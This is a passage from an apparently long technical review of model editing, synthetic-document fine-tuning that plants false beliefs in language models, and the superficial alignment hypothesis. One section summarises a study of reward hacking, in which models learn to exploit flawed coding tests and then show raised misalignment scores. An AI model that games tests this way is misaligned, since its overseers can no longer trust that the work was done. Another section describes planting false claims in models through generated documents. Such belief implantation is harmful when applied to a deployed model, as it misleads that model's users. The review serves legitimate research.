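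ROME succeeded on nearly all the original prompts and 96.4 per cent of the reworded ones when tested on GPT-2 XL, with each edit made to a fresh copy of the model. The neighbour score fell only slightly, from 78.1 to 75.4 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did equally well on the original prompts but cut the neighbour score to 40.4 per cent. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME with a more restrained form of fine-tuning and found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

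For a single isolated change, the covariance does much to protect the model's other stored facts. Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, and said that it was not intended as a practical method for large-scale training. They also noted that it edits facts in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged.

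### Thousands of edits

MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculates many edits together. Let K₁ hold the keys of all the new facts and R the differences between their target values and what W returns now. The change is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the covariance of the old keys multiplied by a number that sets how much they count. MEMIT no longer insists on storing each fact exactly. It minimises the combined error on old and new facts, and spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights).

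This resembles interleaved learning because, in a single linear layer, the formula gives the weights that would best fit all the old and new pairs together, with C₀ standing in for the old examples. But the formula accounts only for that layer's inputs and outputs, and it represents the old keys by a statistical average.

After 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 per cent on the new facts and 88.6 per cent on rewordings, while the score on neighbouring facts fell from 83.5 to 73.7. ROME, which makes its edits one after another, had begun to degrade by 32 edits, and after 10,000 it scored about 50 per cent on all three tests. Guessing would achieve the same score, because each test compares two answers.

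In practice, corrections rarely arrive all at once. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, the neighbour score kept falling, although MEMIT lost far fewer of its earlier edits than ROME did.

AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to prevent this by confining each edit to directions that old keys do not use. It collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and finds the principal directions of K₀K₀ᵀ. It discards every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01, which means every direction that the keys use noticeably. If Û holds the remaining directions as columns, then

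P = ÛÛᵀ and (W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

so a change multiplied by P hardly affects the sampled facts. A further term in the calculation protects earlier edits.

In the two-dimensional example, AlphaEdit writes only along the second axis. The leak onto (1, 0) drops to zero, and the leak onto (0, 1) is 140 per cent, ignoring a term that keeps the update small. AlphaEdit thus takes ROME's weighting toward rare directions to its limit. Its safety depends on whether those directions are really empty or only rare in the sample.

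Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

| Method | New facts | Reworded prompts | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did far better than the others, but its neighbour score still fell by more than 21 points, despite a guarantee that old knowledge stays unchanged. The proof covers only the sampled keys. Neighbours may have keys that lie partly outside the sampled directions, and an edit to one layer also alters the keys that reach the next. On a second dataset, ZsRE, the corresponding score didn't fall at all, but ZsRE draws its control questions from all kinds of facts, and the ROME paper had already warned that such questions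 miss damage to related subjects.

### Why long sequences of edits collapse

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores after 2,000 edits. After 5,000, all three scores were close to 50 per cent in each of the four models they tested. General abilities also declined. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1, and the model had become worse at telling which requests to refuse.

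AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but barely changed Phi-3's answers, and fewer than half of its edits to Gemma 2 succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that these models arrange their layers in ways that break the method's assumptions. Some of their results are puzzling. GPT-J recovered to 97.8 per cent on new facts at 10,000 edits, and edited models wrote incoherent text even when their scores looked fine. The researchers could not establish whether the editing or a fault in the published code was the cause.

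The strongest result on long sequences in 2026 comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. They started from a discrepancy: on Llama 3, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits made one by one, yet the same kind of editing still worked with 10,000 facts in one batch. Their method reproduces the batch result step by step. For a new fact with key k and target value v, their update simplifies to

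W_new = W_old + λ (v − W_old k) kᵀ A⁻¹

Here A is the sum of kkᵀ over the old keys and every edited key so far, including the new one, with λ setting the weight of the edits. The editor calculates k and v with a saved copy of the original model, so earlier edits cannot distort them. In a single layer, the weights after each step are exactly the same as if all the edits so far had been made in one batch.

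Liu and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the size of the weights after t edits. The bound grows in proportion to t for methods that ignore earlier edits, such as the original ROME and MEMIT, and with log t for methods that take earlier keys into account, such as AlphaEdit. It stays constant for the batch-equivalent method. These are worst-case bounds, and they assume that the keys and corrections themselves don't grow, which stops being true as a model nears collapse. The three kinds of method ranked in the same order when the weights were measured. Methods that ignore earlier edits typically last only a few hundred edits, according to a 2025 study of lifelong editing by Thede and colleagues that Liu and colleagues cite.

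The next table shows how the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT performed on Qwen3-8B, in per cent.

| Test | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | 98.8 | 91.3 |
| Reworded prompts | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Neighbours | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5 | 70.5 |

Much of the collapse therefore came from how editors added up their changes, and a better way of combining them can prevent it. The other two rows are less encouraging. Half of the facts failed when the wording changed, even after 1,000 edits. An edit counts as a success here only if the new answer is the most probable of all, so these scores are not comparable with AlphaEdit's.

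The neighbour scores look very poor, but they are hard to interpret without a score for the unedited model. They also depend heavily on how accuracy is measured. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that, under one measure, an unedited Llama 3 scored 35.7 per cent on about half of the CounterFact neighbour questions and zero on the rest. Under another, it scored 97.6 per cent on the first group and 81.2 per cent on the second. The drop from 11.3 to 8.8 is clearer evidence and suggests a slow further loss.

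### Consequences that do not follow

A fact usually implies others. If someone is found to be Prince's sibling, then Prince is also that person's sibling. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these implications ripple effects and built a test of them, RippleEdits. They counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer beforehand. The table gives average accuracy for GPT-2 XL. The MEND editor trains a second network to turn gradients into edits.

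| What should hold after the edit | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the subject stay | Prince's mother | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |
| Logical consequences follow | The sibling's own siblings | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| The new answer leads to further facts | The profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Questions that lead to the subject change | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |

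The first row shows a kind of interference that CounterFact's neighbour questions cannot detect. After a successful ROME edit, the model correctly answered little more than a third of the questions about other facts it could recall about the same person before the edit. The leakage formula suggests why. ROME's key represents the subject regardless of the question, so a question about Prince's mother uses nearly the same key as one about his siblings and receives nearly the whole change. Because the two facts share a key, C cannot separate them. Only the choice of v\* can, and the single penalty on "Prince is a" covers very little of the information a model stores about a person.

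The failed consequences have a different cause. The calculation does not include the sibling's own key, so nothing stored under that key changes. The problem was worse for well-known people. In GPT-J, ROME got 53.8 per cent of logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Repeated training on one sentence left a similar gap in the Zorvathine experiment. An editor could write in the consequences one by one, and *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to do so. However, it still describes logical generalisation as the most challenging type of ripple effect.

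Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. On average this beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, and by 29 points in LLaMA 7B. With the fact in the prompt, the models could often work out its consequences.

### Damage to the structure of what a model knows

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) examines whether errors like the wrong answers about Prince have a common cause in the arrangement of a model's internal representations, or are separate local faults. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on facts about an artificial world of 2,048 entities. The entities were arranged in three rings, each in a different random order, and each fact specified which entity lay one to four places from another. The model recalled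 at least 93 per cent of the facts in each ring, and its representations of the entities also formed rings.

They then used ROME to replace a correct answer with a false one at a chosen distance from it along the ring. Changing the answer to the adjacent entity lowered accuracy by about 2 points on facts from another ring, which the edit should not have affected. The drop was 67 points at distance two and about 75 at distances three and four. Even correcting one of the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average.

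To measure the distortion, Nishi and colleagues compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after an edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

where D is the table of distances. Among the corrective edits, R accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy. The pattern is reminiscent of the penguin simulations, in which a new item did more damage the less it fitted the existing structure. But the corrective edits don't fit that comparison well, since they bring the model's facts closer to the true ring.

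These losses are so large because the network is tiny and all its facts share a few weights. By contrast, one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL lowers the neighbour score by less than three points. To test whether the effect also occurs in a real model, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B a set of 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. When the false answers were off by one month, the model's representations of the months still roughly formed a ring. When they were off by two or three months, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test fell. This agrees with the toy experiment, but it covers only one small set of concepts and doesn't prove that the distortion caused the lower score.

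### Disputes over the tests

Many evaluations use teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer. If the new answer is "New York", the model is given "New" before it has to predict "York", even if it would have begun with another word. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing with letting models write their own answers. Every editing method scored lower without teacher forcing, and the weakest methods' scores fell most.

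*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) argues that even when a model's free-form answer matches the new fact, the text cannot show whether that fact has replaced the old representation. This concern is reasonable given the finding, from the experiments on Angela Merkel's mother tongue, that most facts have a second route through deeper layers. An edit to one layer could therefore override the old answer on the tested prompts but leave it available elsewhere.

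*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) added negation to the tests. It edited models with either a statement or its opposite, then asked either the ordinary question or a negated one. Scores differed only marginally among the four combinations, and the paper concludes that most of the apparent success comes from shortcuts. This is close to what the method implies for ROME-type editors, which search for a vector that makes a given answer likely after a given name. Such a vector can have that effect whether or not the sentence contains "not", so the edit creates an association between a name and an answer rather than a belief about the world.

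*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) reports that the choice of test can change which editor ranks first, and that multiple-choice scoring on CounterFact seems to favour MEMIT. But it also found that MEMIT remained competitive with large numbers of edits while doing less harm on control tasks, so the differences between editors are not all artefacts of the test. Liu and colleagues used a stricter criterion than comparing two answers and tracked general abilities throughout.

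*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests whether edited models can use new facts while following instructions. Its editor, RoSE, scored 64.9 per cent overall on Qwen2.5-7B after 40 consecutive edits. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 67.3 per cent after 20 edits and 59.2 per cent after 40. The paper concentrates on several edits to the same subject, which is hard for any method that finds facts by the subject's key. Even so, these scores after a few dozen edits are far below the 99 per cent reported for editors after thousands of edits on easier tests.

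### When an edit is good enough

ROME and its successors take the old keys into account, which a plain gradient step on a new fact does not, so they interfere much less with directions that are common among those keys. They still interfere with rare directions and with other facts about the same subject, which the standard tests seldom cover. The batch-equivalent method stops this interference from compounding over thousands of edits, but each solution still interferes in the same way.

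Despite these limits, editing is a sensible way to correct a few isolated facts in a model whose weights the developer controls, if users will mostly ask for the facts themselves. The name of a company's new chief executive is a better candidate than the country a city belongs to, because changing the country would also change the answers to questions about the city's language, laws and landmarks. After an edit, the developer should retest other facts about the same subject, using reworded questions that call for open-ended answers. If more corrections are needed later, recalculating all the edits from the original weights is safer than editing a model that already contains edits.

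The evidence favours supplying facts in the prompt, when the application allows it, if updates keep arriving or the facts have many consequences. Some recent editing methods also take this approach. LightEdit, the method in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), puts the new knowledge in the prompt and lowers the probability of the model's original answer, without retraining.

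## Changing a model's beliefs with synthetic documents

Direct edits can change a model's answer without changing what the model infers from it. A developer correcting a false or outdated belief usually needs to change both. Synthetic document fine-tuning attempts this by imitating pretraining. The developer generates thousands of documents that treat the new claim as common knowledge, then trains the model to predict their text. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) tested the method on several models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They use "belief" loosely, to mean behaviour consistent with a claim across a wide range of contexts.

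Most of the experiments replace a true claim with a false one. The developer needs to do the reverse, but the training task is similar because the model has to adopt a belief incompatible with one it already holds.

### Building the documents

One of the planted claims is that cakes should bake at 450°F, although recipes normally use 350°F. The researchers first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including reasons for it and some of its consequences. A claim alone leaves these consequences open. For example, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance doesn't settle whether a year on Earth would still be the same length.

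A language model then extracts a list of key facts from the description. For each fact, it proposes types of document that might mention the fact, such as a textbook or a news article. It develops specific ideas for each type and writes the documents. Finally, it revises them to remove inconsistencies. The researchers train the target model on these documents with the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

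Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model with 70 billion weights. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens, for about $80. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a marker that the model read but did not learn to produce. Without these precautions, the model often brought up the claim where it didn't belong, and even with them it did so somewhat more than the original model.

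The documents' consistency mattered more than their realism. Documents worked best when they stated the claim directly and agreed with the description. Attributing the claim to real experts instead of invented ones made no difference. Wang and colleagues at first credited the revision step with a drastic improvement, but later found that the model writing the first drafts had never received the description, so some drafts contradicted it. Once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly.

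Explicit warnings had little effect. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, but this reduced belief only in the most implausible claims. A developer therefore shouldn't expect to remove an error by training on text that repeats it under a warning label.

### Testing the depth of a belief

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims by how strongly they conflicted with what the model had learned.

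| Type of claim | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts reports of the event |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Contradicts specialist knowledge |
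| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |

They compared synthetic documents with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) for each claim and kept the best one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit.

The first set of tests asked whether the model used the claim when the question didn't mention it. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long hot ovens last. Prompting and synthetic documents both usually led the model to use the claim, unless it was egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed, but it was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to break each description into single sentences with a subject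 and an object. Short sentences lost the context that connected them, and long ones blurred the subject's key.

Prompted and trained models responded differently when the researchers challenged the belief. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that supported the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up. Models trained on documents generally kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model, though their belief in egregious claims was less robust.

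Longer reflection did not reliably help either. In tests of six claims with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, belief did not consistently decline as the reasoning grew to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed sides in at most 10 per cent of its reasoning traces. This is a limited test of what reflection could achieve, because the model only repeated itself beyond about 1,200 tokens and had not been trained to question its own beliefs.

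In the last set of tests, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity, then applied it to the planted claims. In most categories, the probe classified the planted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. But prompted models gave the same result even though they abandoned the claims under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

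A stricter version used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true claims planted together. The researchers trained probes to pick out the false claims, using 59 subjects for training and the one left out for testing. The probes missed every false claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, but caught the less plausible false claims. A successful probe may be responding to a side effect of the documents, which used words for surprise far more often than web pages do. Planting true claims in the same way partly controls for this.

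### Plausibility and prior knowledge

The model's initial view of a claim was a good predictor of how well the training would work. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model, before this training, gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, this probability accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation in results on most tests of belief. The model's own ratings of the claims' plausibility predicted much less.

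This agrees with the theory of schema-consistent learning, in which new items are easy to learn if they fit existing structure. An unreported event resembles the trout, since the model already knows what countries and applications are and only has to connect them. The cubic law resembles the penguin or the second word list, because it contradicts formulas, worked problems and facts about orbits. The theory also implies that conflicting items need longer training on more varied material. Belief in plausible claims held up well when training reused a small set of documents many times, but belief in one egregious claim, that reviewers ignore any code below a certain comment, did not. It fell from 80 to 50 per cent when training used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000 for the same number of steps.

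But the experiment can't show whether the cubic law is harder to instill because it conflicts with a schema or because the model has seen the correct law so many times. Pretraining text states the inverse square law far more often than it reports a golfer's plans. Separating these explanations would require testing a claim that breaks a well-known pattern but contradicts very little text.

A model may keep its old belief even when the new claim passes the tests of depth. Wang and colleagues found that Haiku, after training on the cubic law, used it to solve physics problems. But when shown descriptions of both laws and asked which was real, Haiku chose the inverse square law.

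In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a less visible failure. They studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can begin to misbehave in other ways, but a prompt during training that calls the exploits acceptable prevents the spread. Jose and Stastny tried to teach a model in advance that the exploits were acceptable, using 56,000 documents (about 200 million tokens). The resulting model spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to exploit flawed coding tests, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55 across training runs) than those of models that had not seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

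After training on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that later learned to hack did adopt those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method can form a new association but struggles to override an existing one. They tried to change an attitude to a behaviour, so the result may not carry over to ordinary facts. But it shows that a model can pass every conversational test for a belief without that belief affecting what it learns next.

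### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

A correction should change the beliefs that depend on it and leave others alone. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this by training Llama models with three and eight billion parameters on egregiously false claims and measuring their beliefs with a probe. Training on a false claim about cake raised the average probability of its consequences by 0.27 in the smaller model. In the larger model, that average fell by 0.02, although the probability of the claim itself rose by 0.38. The smaller model's beliefs about unrelated statements also changed more. Each set had only 20 statements, so these differences are tentative.

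Training on false claims also made models worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones in general. In the model with eight billion weights, the gap between the average probabilities of plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral dialogues or truthful conversations did not shrink the gap, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75. Some of the damage may therefore come from an abrupt change in the kind of text, which training on a true correction would also involve.

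*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called reality drift. Synthetic documents often mention invented companies and people, and a model trained on them starts to treat other invented things as real. In one set of experiments on Qwen3-14B, the average probability that the model gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 to 55 per cent. The model extends what it learned about one invented name to others like it, much as the penguin's answers spread to the robin.

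Standard tests can miss this. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found the same confusion in models trained on single false claims, even though the models' scores on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics stayed within noise of the original model's. Wang and colleagues had also reported no substantial effects on general ability in Haiku and Llama.

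### Training before the model becomes an assistant

Nutter and colleagues suspected that the documents were interfering with what the model had learned in post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They therefore trained on the documents at an earlier checkpoint and added the resulting change to the finished model:

θ_new = θ_post + (θ_doc − θ_base)

They call this grafting. Here θ_base is the pretrained model, θ_doc is the same model after training on the documents, and θ_post is the finished assistant. The table gives averages for five false claims in Qwen3-14B. "Reality gap" is the difference between the probability the model gives that real things are real and the probability it gives that made-up things are real. "Decisiveness" measures how consistently the model prefers one item of a pair to the other, from 0 for a coin toss to 100.

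| Version | Belief in false claims | General ability | Reality gap | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Documents after post-training | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Grafting produced slightly weaker belief in the claims than the ordinary method did, which might have explained why it did less damage. The third row shows the ordinary method stopped at a similar level of belief, and a difference in damage remained. The 15-point loss of general ability in the second row is much larger than the losses in the other studies. Some of those studies put a marker at the start of each document. In a separate test by Nutter and colleagues, such a marker removed most of the reality drift but also weakened the documents' effect.

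To find when the vulnerability begins, the researchers trained checkpoints of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 on documents describing an assistant with a strong concern for animals. Training at any stage after the start of instruction tuning reduced the final model's reality gap from 72.1 to between 41.8 and 48.7. An update learned just before instruction tuning left the gap at 69.5 but also produced less of the intended behaviour. The experiments with pretraining checkpoints had suggested that age alone does limited harm, and here training on the documents did much less damage before instruction tuning than after it.

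### Whether the old belief can return

Wang and colleagues took models with planted beliefs, trained them further on mathematics problems, and found no decline in those beliefs. But unrelated training is a weak test of whether the beliefs last, and they left deliberate attempts to recover the old beliefs for later work. Describing the true situation in the prompt weakened the planted beliefs and, on multiple-choice questions, reversed the models' preference.

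*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) is closer to the developer's problem. It trained models on false capitals, then on the correct ones. After 2,048 correction updates, models in which false statements had replaced the true ones preferred the right capital in 96.4 to 100 per cent of comparisons. But in a game used as a further test, correction could reduce the accuracy of these models' decisions more than it did for models that had never learned the errors. A developer who checked only the capitals would have missed this difference. The errors were also recent additions, and an error from pretraining may be supported by far more text.

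Research on removing dangerous knowledge gives the clearest comparison between acting before and after pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that when developers left dangerous material out of pretraining, models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. This was more than ten times the resistance achieved by the best methods applied after pretraining. The recovery experiments with forgotten biographies suggested that late suppression mostly makes knowledge inaccessible rather than erasing it. If so, retraining only has to restore access, which would help explain the difference.

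*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98 per cent of the unwanted material, but more than half of what it removed was harmless, and the training set shrank by over 8 per cent. In *DETER* (2026), filtering combined with suppressing a subject throughout pretraining produced more than twice the resistance of filtering alone. Filtering out an error is also not enough to correct a belief, since the model still needs text that supplies the right answer.

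### Updating a model with recent events

News from after the training data ends is the easiest to add, because training doesn't have to replace an earlier answer. Wang and colleagues compared synthetic documents about true recent events with the same number of tokens of real news articles and found them about equally effective. Synthetic documents are therefore useful mainly where real reports are scarce.

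When real text is plentiful, selecting it carefully reduces the training needed. Öncel and colleagues updated six models with newer web pages and found that 6 billion selected tokens worked about as well as a broader set of 40 billion. Most of the improvement came in the first third of training. The best learning rate for new knowledge differed about tenfold from the best rate for general ability, so a developer has to compromise. The gains survived later supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning eroded some of them in Llama 3.1 8B but increased them in OLMo 2 7B.

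### How much text a deep correction needs

In the available tests, a late correction can become as deeply embedded as pretrained knowledge if the new claim is plausible to the model and the documents are varied and consistent. Variety matters for the same reason as in the Zorvathine experiment. With the number of documents fixed, Slocum and colleagues found that paraphrases of the description worked nearly as well as varied documents on direct questions but much worse on distant reasoning.

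Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. EntiGraph used a similar amount, about 1.7 million tokens per source text. For egregious claims, training on the full 20 million tokens helped. At that volume, a thousand corrections would need 20 billion tokens, which is under 0.1 per cent of Beam's pretraining text and about 2 per cent of its main midtraining stage, so the volume is manageable for a large developer. It is unknown whether a thousand corrections would interfere with one another, since the stricter probe experiment planted only 40 claims together.

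Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid a separate training run for each claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim before each document in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would learn to treat anything placed there as its own knowledge. On simple questions about new claims, the model answered as if the claim were true, without citing the prompt, 65 per cent of the time after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000. The original model did so only 9 per cent of the time, and it usually failed because it named the prompt as its source. When challenged, the trained model abandoned these beliefs more easily than models abandoned beliefs from separate training. The method also worked less well for claims about events after the model's training data.

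Unlike the planted falsehoods, a real correction agrees with whatever accurate text the model has already learned, so an isolated mistake about a minor event should be among the easier beliefs to change. A misconception that is common on the web is harder to change, even though it is false, because pretraining will have presented it many times and in many forms.

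## Whether alignment training adds knowledge or redirects it

Synthetic documents can change what a finished model believes, but most training after pretraining is meant to turn a network that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Researchers call this alignment. According to an influential view, alignment teaches a model almost no facts and only redirects what it already knows. If so, developers must add new knowledge some other way.

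### A thousand examples

The view goes back to *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote many of the others themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

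Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's, the leading model at the time, in 43 per cent of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a LLaMA model trained on 52 times as many examples. Adding 30 sample conversations to the training data greatly improved longer dialogues. With only 13 training examples of refusing a harmful request, the model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

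Based on these results, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The hypothesis combines claims that need different evidence. LIMA directly supports the claim that a model needs little data to learn an assistant's manner. It is also consistent with the claim that alignment, as developers practise it, adds few facts, since 1,000 answers cannot contain many. But the crowd workers only said which answers they preferred, and nobody measured what the model had learned. LIMA did not test the stronger claim that late training cannot add facts at all, and the experiments with PaLM and invented place names contradict it, since those models memorised new facts, though they often lost old ones.

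### What more examples change

The main challenge came from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. On mathematics and multi-step questions, 100 examples were enough to remove most formatting mistakes, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the set grew.

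They also showed that preference ratings can mislead. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The first solved 14.7 per cent of test problems and the second 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, judging with LIMA's own instructions, preferred the first model's answers 84.4 per cent of the time and the second's less than 1 per cent of the time. A judge can prefer answers written in an assistant's style even when they are wrong, so LIMA's ratings are weak evidence of ability.

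To test how well models learn new facts, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ends, such as Miley Cyrus having the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. Each event had a direct question (which artist was it?) and a two-step question (who is that artist's father?). They fine-tuned two models on the direct questions and their answers. One was the pretrained base model, and the other was a copy that had first been trained on multi-step questions about older facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

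| Starting model | Direct questions, before → after | Two-step questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 → 65 | 12 → 37 |
| Trained first on multi-step questions | 32 → 81 | 27 → 55 |

The researchers conclude that practice in reasoning helps a model learn and use new facts. The table only weakly supports this, because the practised model already scored much higher before it saw the news, and on two-step questions it then gained 28 points, compared with 25 for the base model. Practice clearly helped when the event was in the prompt, where the practised model answered 71 per cent of the two-step questions correctly and the base model 34 per cent.

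The experiment still shows that late training can add facts that a model can sometimes use. The direct questions are a poor measure of success because the models were trained on them. The researchers also didn't check what the models had forgotten, so the experiment doesn't show that the new facts were integrated.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

Critics and defenders of the hypothesis often disagreed because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition based on the length of computer programs. For a task T and a target score δ, let

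C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use a model with weights θ

The hypothesis is that many tasks of practical interest are complex on their own but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. For example, a program that solves school mathematics problems without a model would have to include everything needed to understand English and plan a solution, but a short prompt and a few lines of code may be enough if the program can use a pretrained model.

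No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built short ones, whose lengths set an upper limit on C. Some contained a compressed prompt, some contained the weights of a small adapter, and others contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before using it. Each program's length included these data but not standard software libraries.

Before adaptation, the three pretrained models tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs added little.

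The researchers then compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, no program brought the seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 above 1.1 per cent on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best program reached 67.6 per cent but was about 5 million bits long. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored hardly any better. For SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, the best score after pretraining was 58.4 per cent, with a program of about 50 billion bits. Three billion weights at 16 bits each come to 48 billion bits, so that program was probably a complete set of new weights. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score to 82.8 per cent and again made short programs sufficient.

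This restatement answers part of the criticism. Its definition includes the target score, so a good result on a task can require little information and an excellent one far more. That fits the slow gains that Raghavendra and colleagues measured. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be to count as superficial, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

Their definition also allows a different reading of what post-training does. They define the information that a model contains about a task as C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), where C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that works without any model. If one subtracts this quantity for pretrained Olmo 3 from the same quantity for the post-trained version, C(T_δ) cancels out:

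C(T_δ | θ_pre) − C(T_δ | θ_post) ≈ 5,000,000 − 10,000 bits

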